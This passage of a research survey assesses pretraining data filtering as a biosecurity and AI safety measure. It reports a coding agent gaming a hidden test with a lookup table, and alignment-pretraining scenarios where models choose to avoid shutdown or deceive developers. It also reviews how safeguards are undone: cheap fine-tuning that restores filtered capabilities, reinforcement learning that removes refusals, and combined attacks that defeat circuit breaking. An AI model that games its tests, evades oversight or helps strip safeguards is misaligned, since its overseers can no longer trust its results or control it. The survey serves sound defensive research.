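Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter costs less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, a newer relative of the H100. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs and estimate that one run updating all the weights takes close to 10 GPU-hours, or 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. The operation count supports that interpretation, since the run's roughly 12 exaFLOPs take about 10 hours at the speed assumed above.

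The 50-dollar run stopped before full recovery, so "less than 100 dollars" is a guess at what full recovery would cost. Even if the guess is too low, it may not matter much, because the computing for ten times as many tokens would still cost only about 500 dollars.

The more important assumption, which Maiwald and colleagues state themselves, is that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues think the main expense is getting one. They concede that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, but the attacker also needs good text on the missing subject. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that collecting high-quality text for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert input. They expect truly hazardous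 material to be harder to assemble, since WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in.

If that is right, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. This is a loose estimate, and the 200,000 dollars also covered test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Once someone has paid to build a dataset and a copy circulates, everyone else pays only for the GPU. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and how well fine-tuning on it works is poorly understood.

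For protein models, collecting the missing data is almost no obstacle. Most of the relevant sequences are public, and a viral protein in a database is labeled with the name of its virus, so finding it requires no judgment about its content. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of collecting data out of their prices, but warned that it may not be negligible for other kinds of model. Text about a hazardous technique has no such label and is scattered among papers on other subjects. Some of the practical knowledge may never have been written down.

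The two experiments also differed in how much of the missing data the attacker had. The attacker in the protein study had every viral protein that the filter had removed, while the attacker in Deep Ignorance had only a small fraction of the removed data. This may well be the main reason the protein models recovered completely and the Deep Ignorance models did not. However, an attacker doesn't necessarily need all the removed data, because the broadest protein filter had also removed 1.9 million relatives of viral proteins, and the models recovered without seeing those again.

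The documents a filter removes are therefore sensitive themselves. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but not the removed documents. Maiwald and colleagues did not publish the withheld data, the models or the fine-tuning code.

### When coding agents supply the skill

Cheap computing and public data are of little use to someone who can't run the training. Maiwald and colleagues mention that some actors may currently lack that ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says this skills gap is closing, and lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models among the ways language models add to biosecurity risk. It also says data filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

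In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio tested whether coding agents could build a biological tool from scratch, a harder job than fine-tuning. The agents had the training data for a published tool, 12 hours on a single mid-range GPU, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. A hidden test then compared the agent's version with the original. The study covered three tools and four agents, with 72 attempts in all.

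All four agents matched a closed-source molecule-design tool on its main score, the share of outputs that are chemically valid. On ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 110 percent of the original's score when given the full paper and 101 percent when given only the abstract. The weakest agent, Qwen3.8-2.4T, averaged 77 and 68 percent. The tool's published training code reached 89 percent when the researchers ran it under the same time limit.

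No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, even though the test covered only its simplest function. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent success came from programs that returned known protein structures from a lookup table. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent in its best attempt, but almost all of the structures lacked a common element of natural proteins.

An attempt cost between 13 and 31 dollars on average, including the agent and the GPU. The agents may have succeeded partly from memory, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022 and an automated judge found signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts to reproduce it. A high score on one measure also doesn't mean the agent has built a complete tool, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues claim only that agents can reproduce selected functions.

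Developers who keep a tool closed, or restrict who may use it, hope that outsiders can't rebuild it. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests agents for this reason. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5 percent with only the paper's abstract and 92.2 percent with the full paper, so withholding details of the method did little to hinder them. But the agents had the right training data from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it.

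### Controlling the data instead of the model

If weights, methods and skill are all easy to obtain, restricting data is the remaining way to make the missing capability harder to teach. *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes controls on the biological data that would contribute most to dangerous abilities in models. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude from their results that such controls deserve further study.

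The protein experiments give this idea some support. When a filter removed only certain viral families, the 650-million-parameter models got worse mainly at those families and changed little on the rest. Models can't easily infer the missing families from other viruses, so withholding a family's data would deprive them of information they need for that family. Researchers who work on other viruses would lose very little.

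In the same experiments, a public database from 2021 was enough to restore everything Maiwald and colleagues had removed. Controls on data cannot recall the copies that already exist. They could be more effective for data that laboratories have not yet produced, such as measurements of how mutations change a newly discovered virus.

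## What withholding data does not remove

Restricting data makes it harder to train a missing capability back into a model, but a model that never learned a fact can still use it, without further training, if it appears in the prompt. Filtering also limits a model's knowledge more reliably than it changes the model's dispositions, such as its readiness to comply with harmful requests. It leaves general skills in place, and a strong model might use them to work out what it was never taught.

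### Reading the answer instead of knowing it

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models use information they are given. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP collection of biology papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the closed-book version of the test, a model sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees a passage that contains the answer.

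Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept certain facts out of the filtered models' weights, but they had still learned from the rest of the corpus how to read scientific English, and the open-book questions require little more.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this route. O'Brien and colleagues then both fine-tuned the models and gave them the passages. No defense they tested, including filtering together with circuit breaking, withstood this combined attack.

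The attack likely works because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the passage supplies the information the filter withheld. If so, the fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the model any biology. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking on the unfiltered model, so an attacker might not need hazardous text for the fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the passage, a person can use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for their own test, because they designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. It is weaker for work that combines many papers or adapts a published method to new circumstances. Such work requires more than finding the right passage, and the open-book test doesn't measure how much a model helps with the rest.

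The ability to use supplied knowledge can be an advantage when a model runs on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what people connect it to.

### A filtered model with a web browser

OpenAI studied a more demanding version of this scenario before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, reusing the filters from GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build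 such a model from scratch.

They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests and to make it better at biology tasks while it browsed the web. They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. On external tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

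Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to giving the model a browser and training it not to refuse. Filtering prevents neither change. But the study did not test an unfiltered version of the same model, so it can't show how much the filter limited the model. The nearest comparison was o4-mini, a closed model whose developers had not cut the biology data in the same way. The two models had similar general ability, and after similar training against refusals they also did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

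That conclusion applies mainly to weak filtering. By the rough calculation given earlier for filters that miss text, a filter that lets through half of the forget-domain text should slow a model only about twofold, a difference that would be hard to detect between two models that differ in many other ways. The researchers also note that further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the scores more than reinforcement learning did.

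The comparisons date from August 2025, so they don't describe the open-weight models of late 2026. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap has held, the best open models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025, including o3. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that comparable open models already existed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases, each adding little, can still bring open models to a high level of risk.

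### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Some developers have long filtered toxic text from pretraining data to try to remove dispositions, meaning things a model tends to do, such as insulting people or helping with a crime when asked. The results have been mixed.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and fine-tuned them on benign math word problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds one kind of synthetic text to the mixture in the row above. The first addition is harmful web pages that a language model rewrote to explain the harm.

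| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text can't learn to respond to it. The filter also narrowed the corpus and reduced its factual coverage, which may account for some of the 5-point difference. The later rows are stronger evidence, because adding suitably framed text about harmful subjects cut compliance by more than half.

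Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a mechanism. A network represents many features, such as toxicity or the French language, as directions in its activations. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A feature's entanglement is 0 if it has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares its direction completely with another feature. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them lowered their entanglement toward the average.

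Entanglement matters for steering, which shifts a model's activations away from an unwanted direction as it generates text. If toxicity shares its direction with harmless features, the shift damages those too. Li and colleagues therefore pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. When 4chan made up 10 percent of the data, toxicity on a standard set of prompts rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. With weak steering, that model's score fell to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the model trained only on clean text, and both predicted ordinary text about equally well. The benefit began to shrink beyond 10 percent.

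The advantage may extend to jailbreaks, though the evidence is weak. Under strong steering, optimized attack prompts succeeded against the 4chan model on 38.5 percent of 200 harmful requests and against the clean model on 46 percent. The difference is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

This is a poor argument for keeping toxic text in the training data of open-weight models. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can leave it out, and the 4chan model is then the more toxic of the two. Li and colleagues also saw a benefit when they trained the models to prefer better answers, which does change the weights, but fine-tuning can reverse this training.

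### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with Deep Ignorance, where filtering succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for propensities, which a model can show without specific knowledge. For example, a model needs particular facts to answer a virology question correctly, but it can insult someone using words it could have learned from any part of the corpus.

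They tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one not. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers for about 1,200 steps made both comply, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. When the prompt contained examples of compliance instead, the filtered model was much more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did protect the models. The results support the proposal, but both models are small, and the test covers only one kind of propensity.

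Experiments with medical questions help explain the difference. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic sentences usually consist of familiar words, so a model can recognize them only if it has learned what makes the combination toxic.

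In a direct test, filtering did change a model's propensities, contrary to the strict version of the proposal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text about AI, including stories of evil machines, and pretrained a model the same size as those in Deep Ignorance. They then gave it scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on two sets of questions. The researchers wrote synthetic training documents to match the first set but not the second.

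| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model showed little preference between the two actions. Filtering made the model clearly favor the aligned action. Adding stories of well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, worked much better, and was about as effective without filtering as with it. The benefit lasted through ordinary assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.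 Tice and colleagues found that filtering can shift a propensity, but that a model also needs examples of what to do instead.

Filtering seems to remove a propensity only when someone can identify the text that teaches it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning on synthetic records of AI agents instructed to misbehave. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not remove the tendency, which the model may have learned from details such as which tools the agents used and in what order. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model trained on its own outputs under the guidance of a misaligned teacher. Discarding the misaligned outputs before each update made almost no difference. A Llama student gave misaligned answers 39.6 percent of the time with this filter and 39.3 percent without it.

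Filtering examples by their predicted influence on the model can work better than filtering them by visible harm. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a method that predicts which examples in a fine-tuning dataset will cause misalignment. Removing those examples from a set of ordinary conversations, which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, often reduced the misalignment that training added. These three studies concern fine-tuning data, and nobody knows whether such predictions would work on a whole pretraining corpus.

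O'Brien and colleagues' distinction is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but the boundary depends on whether a filter can find the text that teaches a capability. A filter can find facts about a virus because they appear in a limited number of documents that mention the virus. But a model can learn a habit of compliance from almost any text in which someone does as asked, and a few thousand examples are enough to bring the habit back.

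### Working out what nobody taught

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper on the misuse of safety methods, maintains that even a model with strong reasoning can't reconstruct withheld knowledge from what remains. On that view, a model can produce information missing from pretraining only if later training or the prompt supplies it.

Withholding data can keep a model from knowing arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's account number or the year in which someone founded an organization, because it can't work them out by reasoning. But the model can still work out things that follow from what it does know. Marosi and Antal's chess models often found the right reply to a check although they had never trained on one, because they had learned most of what they needed from the rest of the game. Similarly, a model can prove a theorem without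 having read the proof.

Much of biology is hard to deduce from other knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models still performed poorly on viral families missing from their data, even though they had trained on many other viruses. A language model might likewise deduce general principles from a textbook, but not the result of a particular experiment. It is unclear how much of a hazardous capability consists of such results, and the amount probably differs between fields.

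All of this is conjecture for filtered language models. No one seems to have published an experiment that gives such a model strong reasoning ability and plenty of time, then tests whether it recovers the withheld subject. The models in Deep Ignorance couldn't hold a conversation, so their failure on virology questions is weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could deduce.

The same question came up about GRAM, which puts forget-domain knowledge in removable modules. A question-and-answer exchange accompanying the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues concerns an advanced model that reads huge amounts of virology in its prompt and derives dangerous instructions from it. The answer there is that withholding the knowledge still helps, because the model has to process perhaps millions of tokens that it would otherwise not need, and a developer who runs the model can monitor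 the prompt and intervene. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model without the knowledge must reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to detect the attempt.

Monitoring is the stronger part of this defense, but developers can't monitor an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The only obstacle left is the extra computation needed to derive a procedure, and computation keeps getting cheaper. A derived procedure may also be less reliable, since the model has no stored facts to check it against, but that too is untested.

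### Skills made of ordinary parts

Models may not need to rederive some capabilities, because ordinary training already teaches nearly all of their parts. For example, *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced unsafe images after training only on images that a safety filter had not classed as unsafe. Stricter filters didn't eliminate the problem, and when the training data were real web images, the rate of unsafe outputs was 23.1 percent. The models were presumably combining elements that were harmless separately. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate further.

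Cyberattacks are the most important case for language models. Suppose a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length. A reviewer and an attacker both look for this mistake, one to fix it and the other to exploit it. Text that teaches a model to find such mistakes helps with both tasks, as does practice at running programs, reading error messages and trying again.

Roland and colleagues list this overlap as a limitation of every method that shapes capabilities, including GRAM. If an unwanted capability shares too much with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. Cybersecurity was one of the removable domains in their experiments, but it consisted of about 40 million tokens of research papers, and the general training data still contained a large collection of computer code. They also measured success by how well the model predicted further papers,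 not by whether it could carry out an attack.

In a closer analysis, they found that deleting a module increased loss mainly on a small number of tokens specific to its domain. This suggests that a model could lose the specialized terms of security research and still be good at finding errors in code. The direct test would be to remove all security material from pretraining, keep the rest of the programming data, and compare the resulting model on attack tasks with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

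The gpt-oss study offers indirect evidence that specialized knowledge is not the main obstacle. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, giving it a terminal and a web browser. The training barely improved its results on professional-level challenges, and without hints the model solved none of the exercises in simulated networks. It didn't open the browser in 74 percent of attempts, and what it found there helped in only 4 percent. Most of its failures were general, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

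The scores are long out of date, but the pattern of failures is still informative. If a model fails at hacking because it is bad at acting as an agent, then training that makes it a better software engineer should also make it a better attacker, even without added text about security. This inference rests on one model, which had already been through pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if its developers had withheld security text from the start.

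A better filter might not solve the problem. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text related to a subject, but the text that builds a capability may never mention that subject. They suggest choosing which text to remove by measuring its influence on the capability. For cyberattack, that method would probably flag a lot of ordinary code. A developer could still withhold narrower material, such as descriptions of known flaws in particular products, but users could look those up online. Removing the programming data as well would withhold much more of the skill, but it would leave the model of little use for writing software.

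## What narrowing costs in general performance

Removing all programming text is an extreme case. The methods researchers have tested reduce general performance far less, at least by the measures they chose. The table gives the main published figures, in different units because the studies measured different things.

| Method | Study | Cost outside the forget domain | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
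| Document filtering, text | O'Brien and colleagues | Average of four general tests between 0.5 points lower and 1.8 higher | 0.6–0.8% of training |
| Document filtering, proteins | Maiwald and colleagues | Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 | Not reported |
| Token removal | Rathi and Radford | Slight loss in biology, none measurable in other subjects | About 8% for a model of 1.8 billion parameters |
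| RMU on a filtered model | Glarou and Jaggi | General loss up 0.06 | A short fine-tuning run |
| DETER | Glarou and Jaggi | General loss up 0.01 | About 2% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Shilov and colleagues | Same general loss as a model with 5–6% less training | 5–6% to make up that loss |
| GRAM | Roland and colleagues | Same general loss as a model with 6% less training | None in training, up to 10% more active neurons afterwards |
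| UNDO | Lee and colleagues | 4.9 points lower on MMLU | 60–80% of a full retraining |

The loss figures are differences from an unfiltered model of the same size. A rise of 0.06 means the model typically gives the correct token about 6 percent less probability. UNDO's 4.9-point drop is for Gemma 2 2B, which Lee and colleagues repaired on very little text, so a full repair would probably leave a smaller drop.

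### Performance outside the forget domain

O'Brien and colleagues scored every combination of their filters on MMLU and three other general tests: PIQA for everyday physical common sense, LAMBADA for predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag for choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. In the table, "keywords" means the keyword search alone and "both" means the search followed by the classifier.

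| First phase | Annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Keywords | Both | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both | Both | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Both | Keywords | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

The 1.8-point gain in the best average is weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, and that score is unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9 on LAMBADA instead of 47.1, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions raised the score by almost ten points.

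The MMLU scores look more like a real decline. The two models whose annealing data was filtered only by keyword search lost 1.7 and 1.8 points, while the other two lost 0.1 and 1.0. Annealing is the phase with the most scientific text, so removing harmless papers there may matter more than removing harmless web pages earlier. But the evidence is weak, because each model comes from a single training run and the two published MMLU scores for the unfiltered model differ by 0.8 points.

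Filtering reduced general performance even less in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues found that it almost certainly changed loss on non-viral proteins by less than 0.02. At the two largest model sizes, it improved contact prediction on these proteins by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

Filtering biology articles out of Wikipedia training data made models slightly better at general subjects, because they used the freed training steps on other articles. But Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained without biology articles did worse than the unfiltered model on the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, and one trained without biology or any of these subjects did worse still. A model trained with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) scored between the two filtered models on those subjects, although SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

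SGTM increased the model's general loss. The paper puts the penalty at 5 percent of training compute in one place and 6 percent in another. The penalty was larger in the experiment with bilingual children's stories. When the labels missed 1 percent of the Spanish, the SGTM model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80 percent of the way through training.

Biology is also the subject most at risk when a developer removes medical knowledge from a model. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions. The table shows their results for models with a billion parameters, and its last column divides the increase for biology by the increase for medicine.

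| Method | Medical loss | Biology loss | Biology ÷ medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.35 |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.33 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.24 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 0.14 |

By this ratio, token removal is hardly more selective than document filtering, though it removes more of both subjects. However, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3 to 50 percent of tokens, and found that whenever the two filters did equal damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology. Both results can be right, since a document filter strict enough to damage medicine as much as token removal does might harm biology disproportionately.

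DETER has the best ratio at this size, but at 113 million parameters its ratio was 0.26, about the same as RMU's. Its effect on general performance also depends on the strength of suppression. Stronger suppression at first makes medicine harder to relearn with little increase in general loss, but beyond some point general loss climbs quickly and resistance to relearning barely improves. Larger models gain more resistance for the same general loss. Starting DETER later, which made it harder to undo, also raised the biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02 at 521 million parameters.

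### What the tests could miss

An average can hide worse performance on a few cases. The broadest protein filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, roughly 4 percent of the total, because they resemble viral ones. A random sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins would contain about 120 of them. If the model's loss rose by 0.1 on those 120 and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by 0.004, well within the range that counts as no change, even though the model would be noticeably worse for a biologist who studies those proteins.

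An evaluation can also miss a loss in performance because of the subjects it leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They excluded its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. This is a sensible way to test whether a filter works as intended, but it doesn't count lost knowledge of either subject as a drawback, even though medical students need both. They report no apparent net loss only for abilities outside biology.

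The tests are also easy compared with what people now ask of language models. Rathi and Radford's filtered models matched the unfiltered one on exam questions outside medicine and biology, but did very slightly worse at following open-ended instructions, in a single run. None of these experiments tested filtered models on long research tasks that draw on many subjects. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

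Finally, the filtered Deep Ignorance models had enough text left to make up for the missing documents with slightly more than one pass over it. A developer who has already used all the good text available can't replace filtered documents as easily.

### Computation

O'Brien and colleagues report that their most thorough filter used 0.83 percent of the arithmetic operations in training. Half of that went into having a language model write extra examples for the classifier. Running the finished classifier on the corpus took about 0.25 percent of training operations. The total falls to 0.61 percent when the classifier checks only the annealing data.

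Filtering's share is much larger when measured in machine time. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 needed to train a model. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs were probably idle for much of the time, and a better-organized pipeline would waste less. A developer also filters a corpus only once and can train any number of models on the result.

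Token filtering's 8 percent overhead shrinks as models grow because the classifier can stay the same size, but SGTM's penalty is a share of the training run. Making up a 6 percent penalty on a 100 million dollar run costs about 6 million dollars.

Glarou and Jaggi did not give the other methods an extra 2 percent for ordinary training to match DETER's. Doing so would have slightly reduced the differences in general loss, and they list this as future work. UNDO uses by far the most compute, because the teacher's compute brings its total close to that of a full training run.

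Training a GRAM model takes no more compute than training an ordinary model, and its advantage over filtering grows with the number of versions a developer wants. A filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities, so Roland and colleagues had to train five of them to match the five versions from a single GRAM run. For a model like those in Deep Ignorance, one training run would cost about $62,000 at $4 per GPU-hour, and five would cost over $300,000. With filtering, the developer would also have to keep five complete models running.

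The saving lowers quality somewhat. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, GRAM's loss on general topics equalled the loss an ordinary model reaches 94 percent of the way through training, compared with 96 percent for filtered models. In another test with 4 to 20 removable topics, GRAM's figure stayed around 88 percent. At 800 million parameters, GRAM came close to the ordinary model on general text. A server that holds all four modules must store about 200 million more weights.

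### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

On its test set, the Deep Ignorance keyword search caught 98 percent of the relevant documents (its recall), and 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant (its precision). Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to the project's classifier, but the figures describe the keyword search that comes before it. Precision would be far lower on a real corpus, because relevant documents are much rarer there than in the test set, where they made up more than a third.

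Suppose, with invented numbers, that one page in a thousand is relevant, and that a filter catches 98 percent of relevant pages and wrongly flags 8 percent of the others. In a corpus of a million pages:

- 1,000 pages are relevant, and the filter catches 980 of them.
- 999,000 pages are harmless, and the filter flags 79,920 of them.

The filter removes 80,900 pages, of which only 1.2 percent are relevant. On a test set with 1,000 relevant and 1,000 harmless pages, the same filter would flag 980 of the relevant pages and 80 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 92 percent. Precision is lower on the full corpus because it contains far more harmless pages that the filter can wrongly flag. To reach even 50 percent precision there, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless page in a thousand.

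In the first training phase of O'Brien and colleagues, keyword search alone removed 8.42 percent of the documents, compared with 0.94 percent when the classifier also reviewed the flagged documents at the lenient threshold. If the classifier was roughly accurate, only about one in nine of the documents removed by keyword search alone was relevant, and the other 30 million or so were harmless.

General scores hardly moved because 30 million pages are a small part of a corpus of 410 million. But the pages wrongly removed by a search for virus names and laboratory reagents are mostly about ordinary medicine and biology, so low precision mainly harms people who work in those fields. O'Brien and colleagues call this a matter of engineering and expect better classifiers to solve much of it. The classifiers would have to improve a great deal, since a second filter that cleared 90 percent of the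 false alarms in the invented example would still leave eight harmless pages flagged for every relevant one.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A filtered model still answers questions about the missing subject, often badly and without any sign of doubt, when a developer would much rather it declined. When Rathi and Radford asked their document-filtered model how to tell a cold from Covid, it replied that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F and Covid when it is below 70°F.

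Refusal training can achieve this, but how well it works depends on the filter. In the earlier experiment with health questions, the model trained with token removal refused those questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and few ordinary requests. A token-filtered model can use the unfamiliarity of medical words to tell which questions to refuse, but a document-filtered model probably can't, because most of the documents it trained on contain a few medical words.

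The format of the refusal also mattered. When the models only had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. Token removal again did clearly better.

This kind of control is coarse. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of 61-million-parameter models to tell neurology from infectious disease. The classifiers worked much worse for token-filtered models than for the unfiltered one. A developer could therefore train a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble training it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer those about another. This limitation matters less because the model could give little useful information about either branch.

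### Who loses the subject, and whether developers accept the loss

Filtering removes the same knowledge for vaccine researchers as for people who want to build weapons. Viral vectors, which researchers use to carry genes into cells, are one of the six topics in WMDP-Bio. A model that answers questions about them badly is less useful to everyone who works with them, and those people surely far outnumber attackers.

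Developers could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest this for companies that keep their weights private, citing earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. The company could make the full version by training the filtered model further on the withheld text instead of starting from scratch. The protein experiments suggest that this can be cheap, since restoring viral skills to the largest model cost under 80 dollars. Such a low cost makes filtering a weak safeguard, but it also means a legitimate laboratory that has the data can easily repair the loss.

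It is harder to say whether frontier developers should filter at all. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering can help even when a model's weights are private. Classifiers that screen users' prompts stop many attacks but are unlikely to stop every one, and when they fail, a model that lacks the filtered knowledge can reveal less. Resistance to tampering would also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, because it is good evidence that the model really lacks the ability.

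The case against filtering is that it makes a model less useful for science, and some developers get less protection in return. A company that runs the model itself can monitor users, block requests and vet customers, so filtering adds less protection than it does for the publisher of an open-weight model, while the loss of usefulness is the same. Roland and colleagues add that methods such as GRAM would take significant effort to put into production and bring complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is imprecise for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still consider it the safer choice while safeguards added after pretraining remain so easy to undo. Their argument is strongest for open weights. For a closed model with good monitoring, removing a whole scientific field seems excessive, and a narrow filter or a removable module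 looks more reasonable.

Developers say that they filter training data but reveal little more. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that mentioned such filtering in 2025. In February 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work, and in October Maiwald and colleagues called it widely used in production models. Much of the evidence they cite is documentation from 2024 and 2025 for models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is more specific than most, but outsiders still can't tell from it how much the filter reduced general performance.

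### Training on one domain only

Removing one subject does little harm to general performance because nearly all of the corpus stays. Training on a single domain leaves out the rest of the corpus, including most of the text that would have taught the model grammar and general knowledge. Few domains have enough text to make up for that. A common rule for using compute efficiently, which Glarou and Jaggi followed, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 40 million tokens of virology in Roland and colleagues' main experiment would suit a model of 2 million parameters, one four-hundredth the size of the model they trained.

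Roland and colleagues came close to testing this with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own set of neurons, with no shared core. DEMix did poorly when some domains had much less text than others, because each set had to learn the basic structure of language separately from its own domain's limited text. They therefore left it out of their main experiments.

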